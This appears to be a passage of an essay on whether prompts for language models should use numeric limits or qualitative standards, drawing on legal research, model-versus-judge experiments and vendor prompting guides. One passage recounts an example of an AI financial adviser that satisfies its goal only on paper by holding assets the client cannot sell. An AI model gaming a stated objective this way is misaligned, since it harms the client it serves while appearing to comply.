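| Under-inclusion | Allows 30 mph in thick fog | Allows 95 words of padding in reply to a yes-or-no question |

The standard "drive at a safe speed" applies both in fog and on an empty road, but two police officers may disagree about which speeds are safe. A more detailed rule can also help, such as 20 mph near a school or 300 words for a product comparison. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as separate from the choice between a rule and a standard, since a standard can be detailed too. "Be brief" is a simple standard, while an instruction to weigh the customer's hurry against the risk of leaving something out is more complex.

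A word limit only partly fits this account. A tester can apply it with a few lines of code, but a model writing a reply has no running word count to check. A $50 refund limit fits better because the model can read both the limit and the refund amount, although models sometimes act against their own comparison.

### How language models change the costs

A language model can make a standard much quicker to apply. In the example above, if judging a case under the standard took only a tenth of a minute longer than under the rule, the rule would have to be used 5,400 times, instead of 60, before it saved time overall. A busy application may handle that many requests in a day, so quick judgment alone isn't enough reason to choose the standard. Finding a good number also takes work. Typing "at most 100 words" takes seconds, but finding out whether 100 is the right limit requires testing answer quality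 at several lengths.

Computation could also make rules more flexible. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* predicts the rise of "computable standards and dynamic rules" in law. In a prompt, a dynamic rule might be a word limit that the application sets for each request, such as 60 words for a question about an order and 250 for a product comparison.

Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, argues for putting legal standards into prompts, starting from the premise that it is difficult to list every situation in advance. In Nay's example, a client tells an AI adviser to maximise her expected wealth at retirement, and it makes extremely risky investments. The designers then give it a more careful goal, to maximise the chance of a comfortable minimum, but the next version reaches that minimum only on paper, with assets the client can't sell without collapsing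 their price.

Nay would instead tell the adviser to act as a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to serve the client's interests. Courts have applied that standard to many situations, and a model can learn from their opinions. When Nay tested models on questions drawn from US court opinions, OpenAI's newest model in January 2023 was right 78% of the time, its previous release 73%, and a model from 2020 27%. The newer models were better at recognising what the duty requires, but they may still breach it when acting as advisers.

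Unlike a legal standard, the instruction "be brief" has no body of past decisions to clarify what it means. An author who wants that clarity has to supply similar guidance, such as examples of replies that are brief enough and replies that leave out too much.

Nay also cites an experiment showing that numeric rules can be ambiguous. Fifty-two programmers each wrote code to enforce simple speed limits, and their programs issued very different numbers and types of citation from the same driving data. Programmers have to decide questions that a speed limit leaves open, such as whether ten minutes above the limit is one offence or several. Word limits are ambiguous in a similar way because different counters can give different totals, but an author can choose one counter and use it for every reply.

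### Why predictability still favours numbers

Different models can interpret the same standard differently. Researchers asked five leading AI systems whether a company should break a contract when it has a more profitable offer and can fully compensate the other side. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. A developer who wrote "give sensible commercial advice" and then switched models could get the opposite advice from the same prompt. A 100-word limit would mean the same thing after the switch, although compliance might change.

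He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured this disagreement for the kind of principles that companies use to train models. They adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These principles are standards in the sense used here, such as a requirement to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five open models judged whether replies in real conversations complied with each principle.

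For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, including one about desiring only humanity's benefit, the figure was over 85%. These rates are high partly because a single dissenting model counts as a lack of consensus. If each of the five models independently departed from the usual reading 13% of the time, all five would agree in only about half of the conversations. For disagreement to reach 85%, each would have to depart from it about 32% of the time.

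He and colleagues then took the five principles that had caused the most disagreement and tested 12 instructions for interpreting them, such as reading them narrowly by their wording or broadly by their purpose. Disagreement was highest, or nearly highest, when the models had no such instructions. Which instructions helped depended on the principle. Rewriting ambiguous principles also made judgments more consistent.

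The five principles had the most room for improvement, so guidance would probably help less with the others. Models can also agree and be wrong, since five that all read a principle too narrowly would get a perfect score for consistency. Still, the result suggests an easy way to improve a vague length instruction. "Be brief; if in doubt, leave out background but keep every step the customer must take" specifies how the model, and anyone checking its replies, should resolve the usual conflict between brevity and completeness.

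Numbers are also harder to argue with. If a refund depends on hardship, a customer has a reason to claim it, and the model usually can't check the claim. A $50 limit is the same whether or not the customer claims hardship.

### A rule and a standard in front of 61 judges

Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, tested whether rules constrain people more than standards. Their subjects were 61 US federal judges, who decided a realistic but fictitious lawsuit over a car accident. The judges had to choose whether the law of Kansas or Nebraska applied. The researchers varied three things, which gave eight versions of the case:

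- **The court.** Wyoming has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a standard, under which the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case applies.
- **The connection to each state.** The accident happened in one state, and both parties lived in the other.
- **Sympathy.** Either the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic party.

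Judges followed the law about 77% of the time under the rule and less than 50% of the time under the standard. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with about 30 judges in each court the experiment could detect only large effects. The 77% is perhaps the more surprising figure, since nearly a quarter of these experienced judges didn't follow a rule that only required them to identify where an accident happened.

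The judges in South Dakota weren't simply guessing, although flipping a coin to choose between the two states would also give 50%. In their law blog summary, published in Lutzi's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought, by Holger Spamann & Daniel M. Klerman* (2023), the researchers report that judges who should have applied the standard tended to apply the traditional rule instead. Some rulings also avoided a cap on damages. Judges favoured plaintiffs somewhat under both the rule and the standard, but didn't favour the more sympathetic party.

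Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago have repeated experiments on judges, using language models as the subjects. In the first, *Judge AI* (2025), they gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, while precedent influenced GPT-4o. Law students had responded much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

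Posner and Saran then gave the car-accident case to GPT-5, which followed the law every time, under both the rule and the standard. Gemini 3 Pro did the same, though some other models made errors. Like Klerman and Spamann, Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error, but they warn that this may be unfair to the judges. A standard gives judges discretion, and some of the apparent errors may have been legitimate uses of it. They leave open whether perfect compliance makes a model a better or worse judge than a human.

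Posner returned to this doubt in an April 2026 lecture. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that he described the models' consistency as a possible weakness. He asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?", pointing out that the law students also apply the law rigidly.

These experiments are only loosely relevant to numeric limits. The rule about accidents contains no number, and applying it requires identifying a place rather than counting. GPT-5's perfect score therefore isn't evidence that it would keep every reply within 100 words. Its score under the standard is also weak evidence about "be brief", because the researchers compared its answers with a correct one, which made the standard work much like a rule. Klerman and Spamann's paper was also online by 2023, so the case may have been in GPT-5's training data.

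### The text of a rule and its purpose

In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) studied how models treat a limit that doesn't serve its purpose. They ran five experiments with a total of 13 models. In the first, 115 people and four models from 2024 read short stories in which someone's behaviour violated a rule's text, its purpose, both or neither. They then rated how far they agreed that the person had broken the rule.

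The third column of the table describes the researchers' stories about a restaurant. The last column applies the same scheme to a word limit, which they didn't test.

| Text | Purpose | "Dogs are forbidden", to stop pets disturbing customers | "At most 100 words", so that customers can read the reply quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated | Violated | A noisy pet dog | A rambling reply of 300 words |
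| Violated | Not violated | A well-behaved service dog | A clear numbered list of 104 words |
| Not violated | Violated | A squawking parrot | One tangled sentence of 95 words |
| Not violated | Not violated | A friend coming to lunch | A clear reply of 60 words |

Both text and purpose affected the ratings of people and of all four models. Some of the stories had been online before the models were trained, so the models could have memorised how people judge them. The researchers therefore also wrote new stories. A violation of the text raised people's agreement by 3.08 points for the old stories and 2.78 for the new ones. It raised the models' agreement by between 3.08 and 4.2 points for the old stories and between 2.62 and 3.54 for the new ones. Nobody had predicted that the effect would be slightly smaller for the new stories, so the fact that it shrank for both people and models is good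 evidence that the models weren't just repeating published answers.

Each model's ratings varied less from one reply to the next than people's ratings varied from one person to another. The average standard deviation was 1.16 for people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the models, even after the researchers adjusted each model's randomness setting to match human variation. This helps anyone who wants consistent decisions from one model, but it doesn't mean that different models agree.

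Text and purpose still mattered when other experiments changed the system prompt and the numbers on the rating scale. More reasoning made no detectable difference in most models, but gpt-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 gave more weight to purpose at higher reasoning settings. If that carries over to length limits, raising the reasoning setting could make a model more likely to exceed a 100-word limit for a good reason, even with the same prompt.

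*AI and the Law*, by Katz, a legal scholar at Bar-Ilan University, seems to point the other way. Its six experiments, covering about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. In the cases, a legal rule conflicted with a fair result. People balanced the two, but the models mostly didn't. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored fairness, and when told to do justice, they tended to disregard the law. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed little. Asking the models to predict what a judge would decide made them somewhat less rigid, but they were still much more rigid than people.

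The two results are compatible because they concern different questions. Nunes and colleagues asked whether someone had broken a rule, and their stories included the rule's purpose. In Katz's experiments, fairness was a reason to depart from the rule, and the instruction specified whether to follow the rule or fairness. This suggests that prompt authors should state a limit's purpose and the reasons that justify exceeding it, because a model told only to obey the limit may not weigh a safety warning against it.

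Stronger models also seem to make different mistakes from weaker ones. For *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment and two bad alternatives. One applied the statute without regard to the circumstances, and the other relied on grounds that the law or evidence didn't support. For 128 of the cases, the researchers then checked which of the three each model's decision was closest to.

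| Model | Court's judgment | Rigid judgment | Unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |

When the commercial models were wrong, they more often applied the statute's default, while the open models more often relied on unsupported grounds. GPT-5.6 made only eight errors, so its tendency towards rigidity is uncertain, and Gemini's seven-to-five split could easily be chance. The gap in overall accuracy is much clearer. A developer who replaces a number with a standard is relying on the model's judgment, so a prompt that works with GPT-5.6 may need more fixed rules for a small open model.

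Strong models aren't reliable on every standard either. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports on a study of how chatbots apply the law's "reasonable person" standard. The chatbots did well in some areas, but the researchers also found worrying trends.

### What developers recommend

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises reserving words such as "always", "never" and "must" for true invariants, such as safety rules, required output fields and actions that should never happen. For judgment calls, such as when to search or ask a question, it recommends decision rules that describe the relevant conditions.

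In its search example, the model starts with one broad search and searches again only under certain conditions, such as when a required fact is missing or the user asked for a complete list. These conditions limit searching without setting a maximum number. The model can search six times for a hard question and once for an easy one, but a tester has to judge whether each extra search was justified. A limit of three searches would be easy to check but would sometimes stop the model before it found the answer.

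The guide still uses numbers for length. One sample prompt sets a limit of under 400 words and lets the model decide whether bullets would help. Another limits a progress update to one or two sentences. By the guide's own test, the 400-word limit makes more sense as a quick way to tell the model whether the reader expects a page or a paragraph than as an invariant, since nothing goes wrong at 401 words. OpenAI also offers a verbosity setting outside the prompt, which adjusts length without a number or a description. The default is "medium", and "low" gives shorter replies. OpenAI's later guides for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 rely even more on describing the desired answer.

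In July 2026, Anthropic replaced a numeric limit on code comments in Claude Code's system prompt with a standard. The old prompt told Claude to write no comments by default and never to write a comment block longer than "one short line max". The new one tells it to write code that reads like the surrounding code and to match that code's comment density, naming and style.

The old rule was too broad, since a user may prefer more documentation and very complex code may need a longer explanation. Anthropic had accepted this because older models often wrote incorrect comments without the rule. It now considers newer models' judgment good enough to drop the rule. It also found that fixed rules in the system prompt, the user's files and the request often contradicted each other, so Claude had to work out which to follow.

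The new instruction is more precise than "write sensible comments" because it refers to something the model can see. A tester can roughly check whether the model followed it by counting comments per 100 lines in the old and new code. It helps little in an empty project, though, and in a badly documented one, following it means continuing the bad practice.

Anthropic saw no measurable loss on its coding evaluations after removing over 80% of the prompt for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. That result covers all the deletions together, so it doesn't show what effect replacing the line about comments had. Tests of whether code works may also miss bad comments. Anthropic's first tests of its April word limits missed a loss that later tests found.

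Neither company's guide compares results for numeric and qualitative versions of the same instruction. The closest evidence is the strategy lists from Kalibhat and colleagues, which favour a number over "brief" alone, and the 1.2% reduction in Claude Code's output tokens with word limits compared with "be concise". Both comparisons measure how much shorter the text became, but not whether the model wrote more when there was a good reason to.

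### A matched experiment

A better comparison would keep the requests the same and change only the length instruction. For a customer-service assistant, these six conditions would cover the main options:

| Condition | Instruction |
|---|---|
| No limit | None |
| Number | Use at most 100 words. |
| Higher number | Use at most 150 words. |
| Standard | Keep the reply brief. |
| Standard with a purpose | Keep the reply brief, because customers read it on a phone while dealing with the problem. |
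| Number with an exception | Use at most 100 words, unless a warning, deadline or required step would not fit. |

The number and the standard should be about equally strict. If replies in a pilot average 75 words under "keep the reply brief" and 95 under "at most 100 words", the tester should lower the number until the averages match. Otherwise, one instruction could look better just because it allows more text. The rest of this example assumes that the pilot confirmed 100 words as the matching limit.

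Each request needs three versions. In the first, a customer asks how to return a kettle. In the second, the kettle also has damaged wiring, so the reply must include a safety warning and a different return procedure. In the third, the customer adds a long story about buying the kettle, which doesn't affect the answer. Before the test, people who know the product write the shortest complete answer to each version. Suppose these answers are 70, 130 and 70 words long.

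The test needs 6,480 replies, because it has 60 requests in three versions, six conditions and six replies to each combination. The six replies should cover three wordings of the instruction, with two replies for each, so that the result doesn't depend on a single wording.

**Compliance.** A program counts the share of replies within 100 words in every condition. At least two people who don't know which instruction the model received also judge whether each reply in a sample is brief enough for its request. If they often disagree, the standard has no clear compliance rate, which is a reason to make the standard more precise.

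**Variation.** A standard should produce longer replies to requests that need them, but it shouldn't produce 50 words one day and 130 the next for the same request. The tester can separate the two kinds of variation within each condition:

variance of all lengths = average variance within a request + variance of the request averages

Here each version of a request counts as a separate request. A large first term means users can't predict what they will get. The second term is useful if the longer replies go to the requests that need more words. Repeating the experiment with another model shows how much the meaning of "brief" changes between models.

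If 40% of replies have 91 to 100 words when the limit is 100, and 12% do when it is 150, the lower limit has bunched an extra 28% of replies into that range. Replies written without a limit show whether the model is padding short answers or cutting long ones.

**Response to reasons.** The damaged kettle needs 60 more words than the ordinary one. Dividing the actual increase in length by the increase needed gives a simple score:

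response = (length with a good reason − ordinary length) / (needed length with a good reason − needed ordinary length)

A score of 1 means that replies grew by as much as they needed to, and 0 means that they didn't grow at all. The results might look like this:

| Condition | Ordinary request | With a good reason | With irrelevant detail | Response | Required facts, with a good reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
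| Number | 78 words | 96 words | 81 words | 0.30 | 74% |
| Standard | 76 words | 127 words | 98 words | 0.85 | 95% |
| Number with an exception | 79 words | 124 words | 84 words | 0.75 | 94% |

These figures are invented, but they show why the third version of each request matters. With the standard, the model added 22 words when the third version included an irrelevant story, so it was partly reacting to the length of the request. With the number and an exception, it added only five. The first two versions alone would have made the standard look best. The share of required facts is included because a reply can grow by 60 words and still leave out the warning.

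As in other compliance tests, the tester should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole requests, keeping each request's results for all three versions together. The results would apply only to the model, type of request and level of strictness tested. A standard that works for 75-word customer replies might fail for 3,000-word reports.

### When to use a number, a standard or both

A number is the better choice when something outside the conversation requires one, such as a form that rejects long text or a legal limit on a payment. It also suits instructions that several models or teams will use, because the teams involved can agree on a counter in advance. Either the model or other software must be able to apply the number, so an exact limit of 400 words is a poor rule when there is no counter.

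A standard suits work where the right amount varies widely and the model can see what it depends on. For example, the right amount of code commenting depends on how complicated the code is and how the rest of the project is documented, and the model can see both. The model's judgment also has to be good enough, and someone has to review a sample of its decisions. If two reviewers can't agree on what the standard requires, the author should state its purpose, add examples or set a fixed boundary before blaming the model.

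The choice also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If a reply that is 40 words too long only annoys the reader, but a missing warning could injure someone, the instruction should make it easy to exceed the usual length. For payments, an unjustified exception may do more harm than an unnecessary refusal, particularly if customers learn which reasons get them an exception.

Many instructions need both, with each part doing a different job:

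| Task | Number | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Product description for a form | At most 500 characters, which software enforces | Put the most important features first |
| Code comments | None | Match the surrounding code |
| Customer replies | Never more than 200 words | Be brief, but include every warning and required step |
| Refunds | Never issue more than $50 | Pass larger requests to a person if they involve an injury or unusual hardship |
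| Research with a search tool | At most 20 searches, which software enforces | Stop when the evidence answers the question |

A number used as an outer limit should be high enough that good replies rarely reach it. The prompt's author can measure the lengths of complete answers to a few hundred real requests. If 99% have at most 180 words, a maximum of 200 will seldom remove anything useful, and a program can still catch replies that are far too long. The few requests that need longer answers require an exception or a person to handle them.

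If the model starts writing close to 200 words because the prompt mentions 200, the author can take the number out of the prompt and leave it in the program. The model then works only from the standard, and the program sends any reply over 200 words back to the model. Each long reply requires an extra call, so this is worth doing only if such replies are rare.
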